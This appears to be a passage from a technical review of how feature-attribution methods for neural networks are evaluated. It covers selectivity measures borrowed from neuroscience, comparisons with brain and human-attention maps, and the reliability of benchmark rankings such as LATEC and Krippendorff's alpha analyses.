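| Mean inside | Mean outside | Standard deviation of each | Index | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 |

The first two maps have the same index, but the second is harder to use because the scores inside and outside the region overlap more. If the scores are normally distributed, a random pixel from inside the region outranks a random pixel from outside it 92 percent of the time in the first map and 80 percent in the second. The third map is the first with 1 added to every score. This leaves the ranking and d′ unchanged but cuts the index to a third, so the index depends on where a method sets its zero.

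Neither measure depends on the size of the region, unlike the share of the total score that falls inside it, which most benchmarks with planted features use. For the first map, that share is 17 percent if the region covers 5 percent of the image and 80 percent if it covers half.

In the borrowed d′, the standard deviation describes how scores vary between the pixels of one map, rather than how a neuron's responses vary between stimuli. Neighbouring pixels often have similar scores, so a map provides fewer independent observations than it has pixels.

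### Why signed scores break the index

Many attribution methods give negative scores to evidence against a class. The sum $A+B$ can then be close to zero or negative, which makes the index meaningless. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they subtract a neuron's resting activity from its response, and they have tried several fixes. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* (2024) cuts off index values above 1 or below −1. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2021) uses $|A|+|B|$ as the denominator. The table applies both fixes to attribution scores.

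| Mean inside | Mean outside | Index | Cut off at ±1 | With $\lvert A\rvert+\lvert B\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | undefined | undefined | 1 |
| −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

In every row, the mean is higher inside the region than outside. The first two maps differ only slightly, but clipping the values gives one the best possible score and the other the worst. Changing the denominator corrects the sign, but then any map with a positive mean inside and a negative mean outside scores a perfect 1, even if the means are only 0.01 and −0.01. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* (2026) sets the index to 1 in such cases, which has the same drawback.

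Taking the absolute value of every score before averaging keeps the index between −1 and 1, but positive and negative noise no longer cancel. If the scores outside the region are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, their absolute values average 0.24. When the mean inside is 0.8, the index is then 0.54 instead of 1.

The denominator of d′ cannot be negative, so d′ handles signed scores better. It still fails if positive and negative scores cancel inside the region. For example, if half the relevant pixels score 1 and the other half −1, their mean is zero and d′ misses them.

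### Comparing attribution maps with maps of brain activity

Brain researchers have published thousands of studies on which regions are active in which tasks, and these can serve as a reference for attribution maps. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, used this reference to compare nine attribution methods. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise a person's mental state from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity. One dataset covered movements of the hands, feet and tongue, another looking at faces, bodies, places or tools, and a third heat pain and social rejection. The networks' average accuracy on new participants was 96, 78 and 89 percent, respectively.

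One kind of reference map came from a general linear model, which tests each voxel separately for a difference between one mental state and the others, so its result is essentially a t-map. The other kind came from NeuroQuery, which draws on 13,459 publications to predict where activity should appear for a phrase such as "face perception". Agreement with both kinds was measured by mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships.

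The study tested faithfulness by counting how many of the highest-scored voxels had to be set to zero before the network's accuracy fell to chance. It also ran both randomisation tests, one with random weights and one with shuffled labels.

| Methods | Agreement with brain maps | Faithfulness | Randomisation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | better | worse | better |
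| SmoothGrad | better | worse | worse |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | worse | better | better |
| DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient times input | worse | better | worse |

DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over many reference inputs, was the only method to do well on both faithfulness and randomisation. No method did well on both faithfulness and agreement with brain maps.

Thomas and colleagues explain this trade-off by redundancy. Neighbouring voxels often carry the same information, so a network may use only some of them. A t-map marks them all, while a faithful map of the network marks only those it uses. This explains why a faithful map can disagree with a t-map, but not why gradient maps agree with the t-map better. If a network ignores a voxel, the gradient for that voxel is zero too. The explanation therefore works only if the networks respond at least weakly to many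 of the redundant voxels.

The removal test may have contributed to the split. Picard and colleagues showed that, in a linear model, setting features to zero favours gradient times input and closely related methods. Most of the methods that scored highest on faithfulness are of this kind. The gradient maps also used absolute values, so their highest-scored voxels could include evidence against the correct state. In some cases accuracy fell below chance, which suggests that the altered scans resembled a different mental state rather than carrying no information.

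Guided Backpropagation did better than DeepLIFT on randomisation only in the sense that its maps changed more. The test also compared a trained network with an entirely random one, which does not show whether a method ignores the last layers. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the findings of Adebayo and colleagues.

The test of agreement leaves out an important trivial map, the input scan itself. The reference map from the general linear model summarises the same scans that the networks received as input, and Thomas and colleagues put the attribution maps through almost the same group analysis. A method that returned the input scan unchanged would therefore match the reference almost perfectly, so high agreement does not show that a map depends on the network.

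An earlier version of the study, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022), called this agreement "biological plausibility", which is apt because a plausible map marks the regions one would expect from the literature. The final paper recommends Guided Backpropagation to researchers who mainly want to learn about the brain, because its maps agreed best with the references. But those researchers can compute a t-map directly. They need a network to find what a t-map misses, such as voxels that are informative only in combination, and marking those voxels lowers a method's score on this test.

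### What the reference map rewards

McClure and colleagues used a reference that is closer to a decoder's task. They subtracted the average activity over all classes from one class's typical activity, using fMRI scans of 965 people doing seven tasks. Each person had a separate reference map, so an attribution map could score higher for showing what was specific to that person.

The study that found the benefit of adversarial training (see the previous section) also found that SmoothGrad improved on the plain gradient and that gradient times input agreed least with the reference maps.

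Gradient times input scores low largely because of the reference map it is compared with. Suppose a motor region is inactive during a language task. Activity there would be evidence for movement, so the reference map gives the region a negative value, and the gradient can do the same. Gradient times input gives it a value near zero because the input is near zero. That value correctly reflects the region's small contribution to this output, but the reference map shows which activity would count for or against the class.

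McClure and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's noise level to maximise agreement with the reference on validation data, which further weakens the comparison. Adversarial training also changes the network itself, so the better agreement may come from the network using different voxels rather than from a more accurate map.

### Brain scans with a known signal region

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tried to establish which region a network has to use, working with structural MRI scans, which show anatomy instead of activity, from about 45,000 people. To show why attribution methods need checking, they give the example of a network that predicts age from a brain scan. LRP suggested that the network relied more on the brain's fluid-filled ventricles for patients with multiple sclerosis than for healthy people, while SmoothGrad suggested that it relied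 on them less.

A network that predicts the volume of one brain structure can normally use the rest of the brain as a clue, because head size and age affect many structures at once. To remove these clues, Siegel and colleagues changed the target and left the scans as they were:

1. Measure one structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, in every scan.
2. Summarise the shared variation in many other anatomical measures with principal components.
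3. Predict the chosen measure from these components with a regression.
4. Train a network to predict the remainder, which the components cannot explain.
5. Remove the structure from the scans and check that the network can no longer predict the target.

In the last step, the share of variance explained fell to about zero. Siegel and colleagues therefore treated any score outside the structure as an error. They measured selectivity mainly by relevance mass accuracy, the share of absolute scores inside the correct region.

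Grad-CAM often failed to find the structure. LRP, with rules common for photographs, gave high scores to unrelated regions and seemed to highlight strong contrasts such as the edges of the ventricles. SmoothGrad did best overall. It also did well when the target combined two structures or measured small lesions in different places, although its maps needed smoothing and thresholding.

The check in the last step cannot rule out suppressor variables. Suppose the caudate's volume is $s + d$, where $d$ reflects head size, and the target is $s$. The rest of the brain contains information about $d$ but not about $s$. The best model takes the caudate's volume and subtracts an estimate of $d$ from other regions, like $x_1 - x_2$ in the first section. Removing the caudate makes prediction impossible, but the model also uses those other regions, so a correct map of the model would mark them.

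Siegel and colleagues mention suppressors as a problem for real applications. SmoothGrad's results suggest that the problem was limited in their networks, because gradients normally mark suppressors and SmoothGrad's maps were mostly concentrated on the target. But this argument assumes that SmoothGrad's maps are correct, so it cannot prove that all the scores LRP gave to other regions were errors.

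On ImageNet photographs, the ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM ahead of SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues conclude that methods developed on photographs do not transfer to brain scans without adaptation. The type of reference probably changed too, since photographs have no corrected targets and the relevant region is presumably the annotated object. Even so, the reversal is a good reason not to choose a method for brain scans based on its results on photographs.

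They do not regard LRP as fundamentally flawed. Its simplest rule, which amounts to gradient times input, performed well on their brain scans. The problem may lie in rules that favour positive contributions. These rules can help outline an object, but they discard evidence that lowers a predicted volume.

### Comparing attribution maps with human vision

For photographs, researchers can compare attribution maps with the places people look at. A common measure is the normalised scanpath saliency (NSS). It rescales a map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled scores at the $N$ points $p_k$ where people's eyes rested:

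$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\phi_{p_k}-\mu_\phi}{\sigma_\phi}$$

Random scores give an NSS of zero on average. In the first map of the illustration above, suppose the relevant region covers 5 percent of the image and all the fixations are spread evenly within it. The whole map has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the NSS is about 1.7. Like d′, NSS works with negative scores and doesn't change when a constant is added to the map.

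Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (2021), used behavioural tasks as well as eye movements. They ran 79 experiments with 7,810 participants, but used only 25 images, because mapping human responses across a single image took over a hundred people. Participants rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot on the image had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The researchers took three further measures from existing eye-tracking data.

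These human maps differed considerably, with correlations between them ranging from 0.14 to 0.86. Langlois and colleagues combined them into one map per image that captured as much of their shared variation as possible. They smoothed each network's maps by the amount that gave the best match and calculated the ordinary correlation instead of NSS.

| Type of map | Average correlation with the combined human map |
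|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation and variants | 0.51 |
| Attention modules built into the network | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM and related methods | 0.27 |

The best single result, 0.71, came from Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad on AlexNet, one of the oldest and simplest networks in the study. The attribution method explained 36 percent of the variation in the results, the architecture 25 percent, and the training data less than 2 percent.

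Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the marked regions help recognition. They multiplied photographs by AlexNet's attribution maps, so that only high-scoring areas remained visible, and showed the results to people for a fifth of a second. People recognised the content better when the map came from the same photograph than when it came from another. This advantage was largest for Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad. Networks also recognised photographs better through the matching human map than through another image's map.

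This shows that the regions contain information useful to both people and networks, but not that the attribution maps describe how a network reaches its output. Matching maps would probably outperform mismatched ones even if an edge detector had produced them. Langlois and colleagues note that older models of visual attention without deep networks predict the human maps about as well.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that gradient-based maps could agree with human attention merely because the maps emphasize edges, which also attract people's attention. They also cite two user studies that tested whether maps help people predict a network's answers. One found no improvement and the other found only a weak one.

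Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, used a harder test, based on which images people find difficult. They showed people photographs for a tenth of a second, had them choose between two objects, and recorded the accuracy for each image. They then repeated the test with masked versions. When only the object was visible, people were right 93 percent of the time, but their accuracy on each image had a correlation of only 0.38 with their accuracy on the original. Masks based on the image parts that had helped people most in earlier trials lowered accuracy to 83 percent but raised the correlation to 0.56. A map that outlines the object perfectly can therefore explain poorly how people recognise it.

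The masks made from attribution maps kept only the highest-scored pixels. In tests between pairs of networks, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image gave the best match in behaviour (average correlation 0.73) and deconvolution gave the worst (0.66), though the difference was small. Noise-averaged gradients also matched monkeys' behaviour better than deconvolution did.

For humans, the evidence is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value of 0.009 for the difference between the two methods, but its t statistic of 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.059. The tested values were also not independent, because they came from the same 40 images at different levels of masking.

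### Do selective units matter to a network?

The measures borrowed from neuroscience describe responses, and a strong response does not prove that something is important. He et al. make this point about the brain, where locating a function by its activity gives only a correlation. In artificial networks, researchers can test importance directly by ablating a unit (switching it off) and measuring the loss in performance.

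Leavitt and Morcos review such tests for class-selective units, whose responses differ strongly between classes. In a 2018 study, Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were no more important to a network than unselective ones, and perhaps less so. Radford and colleagues had found a unit in a language network that tracked the sentiment of reviews. When Donnelly and Roegiest switched that unit off, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

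Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding for single units, but when they switched off many units together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

Redundancy can explain part of this disagreement. If two units serve the same function, removing only one has no effect, as with the photograph of two dogs in the section on removal tests. A small effect from ablating one unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit is unimportant.

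Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on class selectivity during training. The resulting networks could solve the task without much selectivity, and some performed better with less of it. However, an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, may still use its selective units.

The measures of selectivity also disagree with one another. For example, suppose unit P has an average response of 2 to faces and 1 to objects, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. Unit Q has an average response of 11 to faces and 10 to objects, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both.

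| Unit | Index | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.05 | 2 |

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, set the threshold for face selectivity at 0.3 for the index and 0.65 for d′. With these thresholds, P would count as face-selective only by the index and Q only by d′. They applied both measures and two statistical tests to a network trained to recognise faces and objects. Up to 20 percent of units were face-selective by the index, compared with at most 3 percent by the other three measures. For whole kernels, the learned pattern detectors of a convolutional layer, d′ gave the highest share, at up to 35 percent.

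Different thresholds could explain much of the gap in these percentages, but not the differences in ranking. Lado and Dobs compared each measure's ranking of kernels with a ranking based on the damage from switching them off. The index came closest, but the correlation was only 0.29 in magnitude. The other three measures ranked the kernels similarly to one another, but differently from both the index and the switching-off results.

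Two results from this study can be used to defend selectivity. First, the network has a distinct set of face-specific kernels, and switching them off impairs face recognition in particular. Specialised parts can therefore matter causally, even if the usual measures identify them poorly. Second, Lado and Dobs found that a simple classifier could identify faces about equally well from 96 kernels, whichever measure was used to choose them. The kernels chosen by each measure may therefore carry useful information, but a comparison with 96 randomly chosen kernels is needed to show whether selectivity is the reason.

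Leavitt and Morcos propose a stricter test that could also apply to attribution maps. If selectivity for curves matters, switching off curve-selective units should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are. Similarly, changing a region of a map's input should alter the output in proportion to the region's score. A high selectivity index or a close match with a brain map cannot replace this test, because neither involves changing the input or the network.

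## How reliable the rankings of attribution methods are

A metric gives each map an attribution method produces a quality score, such as the area under a deletion curve. A benchmark usually averages each method's scores over many inputs and ranks the methods by their averages. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether such a ranking also holds for single images and whether another metric would produce the same ranking.

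They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and made maps for all 10,000 test images. To make the maps, they used the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP, an edge detector, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores. Two of the metrics were removal tests, one removing the highest-scored pixels first and the other the lowest-scored. A third, faithfulness, removed one pixel at a time and correlated the drops in output with the pixels' scores.

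### Agreement between images

To measure how well the images agreed on the ranking, they borrowed Krippendorff's alpha from psychological testing, where it measures agreement between raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For rankings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two images. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two ranks drawn at random from all the ranks in the data. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random.

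Suppose three methods, A, B and C, are ranked on two images, and on the first image A ranks first, B second and C third. The pooled ranks from both images are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the 15 possible pairs of these ranks have an average squared difference of 1.6.

| Ranks of A, B, C on the second image | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.58 |
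| 3, 2, 1 | 2.67 | 1.6 | −0.67 |

With thousands of images, alpha is almost exactly the average rank correlation between pairs of images. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues found values from 0.04 to 0.48, depending on the metric and the fill value. The highest value was 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which got a similar rank on most images.

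For example, with only two methods, alpha is 0.04 if one wins on 60 percent of the images and 0.48 if it wins on about 85 percent. With 10,000 images, a 60 percent share of wins has a standard error of only half a percentage point, so it is clear which method wins more often on such images. But anyone who uses the winner on a single image still has a 40 percent chance of getting the worse map. A low alpha therefore means that the benchmark is a poor guide to which method will do better on the next image, even if it reliably shows which does better on average.

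### Agreement between metrics

The ranking of methods by average score also depended on the metric. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels first and replaced them with the mean colour, gradient times input did best. When they removed the lowest-scored pixels first, it came last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best.

Part of the reason is that the lowest-scored pixels in a map with negative scores are evidence against the class rather than irrelevant pixels. The network gave 59 percent of the images a probability above 0.99, so removing that evidence could barely raise the output. On the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less, the methods with negative scores did beat a random order.

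For SHAP, the drops in output in the two removal tests had a rank correlation of 0.77 across images, even though a good map should produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second. For some images, the output drops sharply after almost any change, so they would show a large drop in both tests. A correlation across images can therefore reflect how fragile the predictions are instead of how good the maps are.

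Gevaert and colleagues compared over a dozen methods on eight image collections. They found low correlations between most metrics, but fairly high ones between versions of the same metric with different fill values (0.75 to 0.87 for deletion on ImageNet), and concluded that one fill value is usually enough. Since they too calculated the correlations across images, the ranking of the methods could still change with the fill value, as Picard and colleagues found.

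### When the higher mean belongs to the method that usually loses

Comparing methods image by image makes sense because images differ so much. In the 2022 version of their study, Gevaert and colleagues did this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which they chose because the scores may not follow a normal distribution. For each image, they subtracted the score of a random map from the score of the method's map. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the method is no better than random, the two sums should be similar.

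The version published in 2024 instead uses a paired t-test, with a correction for testing many methods. The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.50 and 0.40 on two images and loses by 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.08 on eight others. A's mean is higher by 0.054. But when the differences are ranked by size, the ranks of A's wins add up to 9 + 10 = 19 and those of its losses to 36, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.43).

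Now suppose there are 100 images with the same pattern:

| Measure | Result | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.054 | A |
| Paired t-test | p ≈ 0.009 | A |
| Share of images won | 20% against 80% | B |
| Wilcoxon test | p ≈ 0.014 | B |

Both tests are valid, and a benchmark should report the results of both. A user who mainly wants to avoid very bad maps should look at the mean, and one who wants the better map as often as possible should look at the share of wins.

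When Gevaert and colleagues compare two methods directly, they report the share of images on which each one wins. They compared DeepLIFT with the slower DeepLIFT SHAP, which had very similar results against the random map. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT SHAP won on 60 to 80 percent of the images by most metrics. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits the ranking reversed, and DeepLIFT won on most images by almost every metric.

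Results of the weight randomisation test also varied between datasets. XRAI, which sums Integrated Gradients scores over image regions, passed the test on images of digits but failed on other datasets. Its developers had run this test only on digits.

Most metrics ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image, though less so on the digits and on small pictures of clothes. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot study to select metrics with a high alpha and low correlations with one another. In their pilot, on 64 ImageNet images, they dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. This removes noisy metrics, but it cannot show that the remaining ones are valid. For example, a metric that counted the pixels with a score of exactly zero would have a high alpha because it would rank many methods the same way on almost every image, but it would not measure whether any map is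 right.

### LATEC and the averaging of ranks

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, introduced LATEC, a 2024 benchmark meant to make rankings more reliable by using many metrics at once. It tests 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs and other 2D images, 3D medical scans, and point clouds, which describe a shape by points on its surface. Each kind of data has three datasets and three network architectures. Some methods work only with certain networks or data, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network.

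Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness (how well a map reflects the model's behaviour). Six measure robustness (how little the map changes when the input changes slightly). Three measure complexity and rate a map higher if its scores are concentrated on few features.

The faithfulness metrics often ranked the same method differently. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks these metrics gave a method varied less than random ranks would. On image data, the ranks did so in only 44 percent of cases on average. They did so in every case for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs from the data, and in no case for Occlusion. In the overall results for images, Occlusion ranked third when the test removed regions but sixteenth when it removed single pixels.

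To combine the results, they standardise the scores and take the median for each dataset and network. They then average these medians and rank the methods separately for each metric. They report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks; the standard deviation shows how much the metrics disagree. Ranking the methods before averaging across metrics prevents a metric with a wide range of values from dominating the result.

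Klein and colleagues name Expected Gradients as the top method, because it consistently ranks among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Its positions by mean rank support this for images, but not for point clouds:

| Data | Methods | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 2nd | 1st | 17th |
| 3D scans | 17 | 4th | 2nd | 7th |
| Point clouds | 14 | 8th | 8th | 11th |

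For faithfulness on images, DeepLIFT SHAP had a better mean rank than Expected Gradients (4.8 against 5.9). On 3D scans, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order, which is largely their order in the results table. Tied scores could have caused this. Without those three metrics, Expected Gradients would come second on 3D scans, behind DeepLIFT.

Averaging ranks works best if the metrics make independent errors. Here, at least six of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore features, so they can share the problems of removal tests, and averaging won't cancel a shared error. Metrics can also agree without being reliable. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because these metrics treat each pixel separately and so can score a map of scattered dots as simpler than one compact patch.

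LATEC's rankings mostly carried over between datasets of the same kind. Klein and colleagues expect a ranking to carry over only if the data are not too different, which may be why LATEC's results seem to contradict those of Gevaert and colleagues. DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP swapped places between tiny greyscale images of digits and large colour photographs.

### Testing the metrics with dummy methods

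LATEC includes no trivial maps, so it can rank attribution methods but can't show whether any of them is good. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) uses trivial maps to test the metrics themselves. It applies 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three trivial maps: random scores, an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of the image that fades toward the edges. The tests use 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

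No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies low in every setting. Two removal tests ranked random scores well on ResNet50. One metric, which checks whether the output keeps rising as more important pixels are added, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

The robustness metrics had a different weakness. The blob never changes, so it is perfectly robust by definition on two of the three metrics. A good robustness score is therefore of little use unless the map is also faithful.

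A high rank for random scores is clear evidence against a metric. A high rank for the blob is weaker evidence, because photographers tend to put the main object in the centre, and the blob may cover the pixels that the network uses. If it does, its good score is correct, and any method that scores lower has done worse than a guess based on where objects usually are.

### The choice of threshold

Some metrics compare the part of a map above a threshold with a region that people have marked. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, examined the choice of threshold with seven methods and 500 photographs of skin lesions. The metric was intersection over union, which is the area shared by the thresholded map and the lesion divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the results for four of the methods, with each map scaled from 0 to 1.

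| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME moves from fourth place to first as the threshold rises, because the other methods lose area while its score stays the same. Aksoy addresses this by calculating the area under the curve for 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. By this measure, XRAI comes first and LIME second.

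Aksoy also states that the threshold can change rankings by over 200 percentage points, but this figure is the change in the gap between one method's score at a single threshold and its area under the curve. Plain Integrated Gradients had the largest change, yet it ranked last at all three thresholds.

Averaging over thresholds avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold, but the result still depends on the arbitrary choice of scaling. If one pixel scores ten times as high as any other, scaling reduces all other scores to 0.1 or below, which excludes those pixels at nearly every threshold. Keeping a fixed percentage of the highest-scored pixels would avoid this. Neither approach shows whether the network used the lesion at all, which is the general problem with human annotations.

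### The choice of trained network

A ranking based on one network may also depend on chance in that network's training. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They used 873,710 recordings and, for each of nine diagnoses, trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All the networks were accurate.

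The table shows three of the results. Self-consistency is the average correlation between maps of the same recording from networks with different starting weights. The last column gives the networks' performance after the researchers replaced the highest-scored 30 percent of the data with interpolated values and noise. A lower value is better for the method. Performance was above 0.95 before the replacement, and chance level is 0.5.

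| Method | Self-consistency | Performance after removal |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Most other methods | – | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.92 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.29 | – |

SmoothGrad did best on both measures. But when Arends and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the maps from SmoothGrad, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation all kept some correlation with the originals. The researchers conclude that these maps do not depend fully on what the network has learned. That conclusion is less certain than the removal result, because it comes from a single network and because Binder and colleagues showed that correct maps can also keep some similarity after randomisation.

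Self-consistency is hard to interpret too. Arends and colleagues rely on the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same map. But equally accurate networks can compute different functions, in which case correct maps should differ. An edge detector would have perfect self-consistency because it ignores the network. Low values are still a warning for doctors who hope to learn about a disease from one network's maps, whether the method or the network is responsible.

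### An impossibility theorem

Even a method that reliably ranks first may not let users answer their question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for the common question of how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, it gives every feature the score that its own function would get alone.

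Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Any rule the user follows has some probability of giving the right answer for the least favourable rising model, and some probability of doing so for the least favourable falling model. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in this sense the attribution is no better than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours.

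The two main assumptions are that the reference inputs include values of the feature outside the small range the user asks about, and that the set of possible models includes ones that combine either behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

Three models with a single feature show why the theorem holds. The input is 2 and the reference input is 0.

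| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated Gradients or SHAP | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(x, 3-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces all three scores to be 1, but a small increase in $x$ raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. Sundararajan and colleagues used the second model to show the weakness of gradients, but its gradient of zero is the right answer to a question about small changes.

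Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks for each and testing 20 inputs per network. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to detect features to which the output was unusually sensitive. They determined the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range.

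Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing on both tasks. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, whereas users normally look at whole regions.

The theorem still allows attribution methods to be reliable in several cases where the model or the task is restricted. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient gives the right answer for any differentiable model. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, including nonlinear ones, a complete and linear method is also exact for the different task of predicting how much the output would change if a feature returned to its reference value.

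The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training may rarely produce. The experiments address this concern, as does a calculation for the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$ and with suitable reference inputs, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 percent of these models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state exactly what they want to know, then answer that question directly by running the model repeatedly with changed inputs, although this takes more computation.

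### Whether better scores help users

A higher score on a correctness metric matters to most users only if it helps them do something better, such as noticing when a model is wrong. There is little evidence that it does. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated the helpfulness of ECG attribution maps on a scale from −3 to 3 and gave an average of 0.66, or slightly helpful. This rating does not show whether the clinicians made better decisions with the maps, or whether they would have rated a more faithful map higher.

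The large comparisons by Gevaert, Klein, Stassin and their colleagues did not test this either, since they scored maps without giving them to users. A direct test would give one group maps from methods with high faithfulness scores and another group maps of the same predictions from methods with low scores, then measure how well each group predicts the model's output on changed inputs. It would also need a third group without maps, because both kinds of map could make people's predictions worse.
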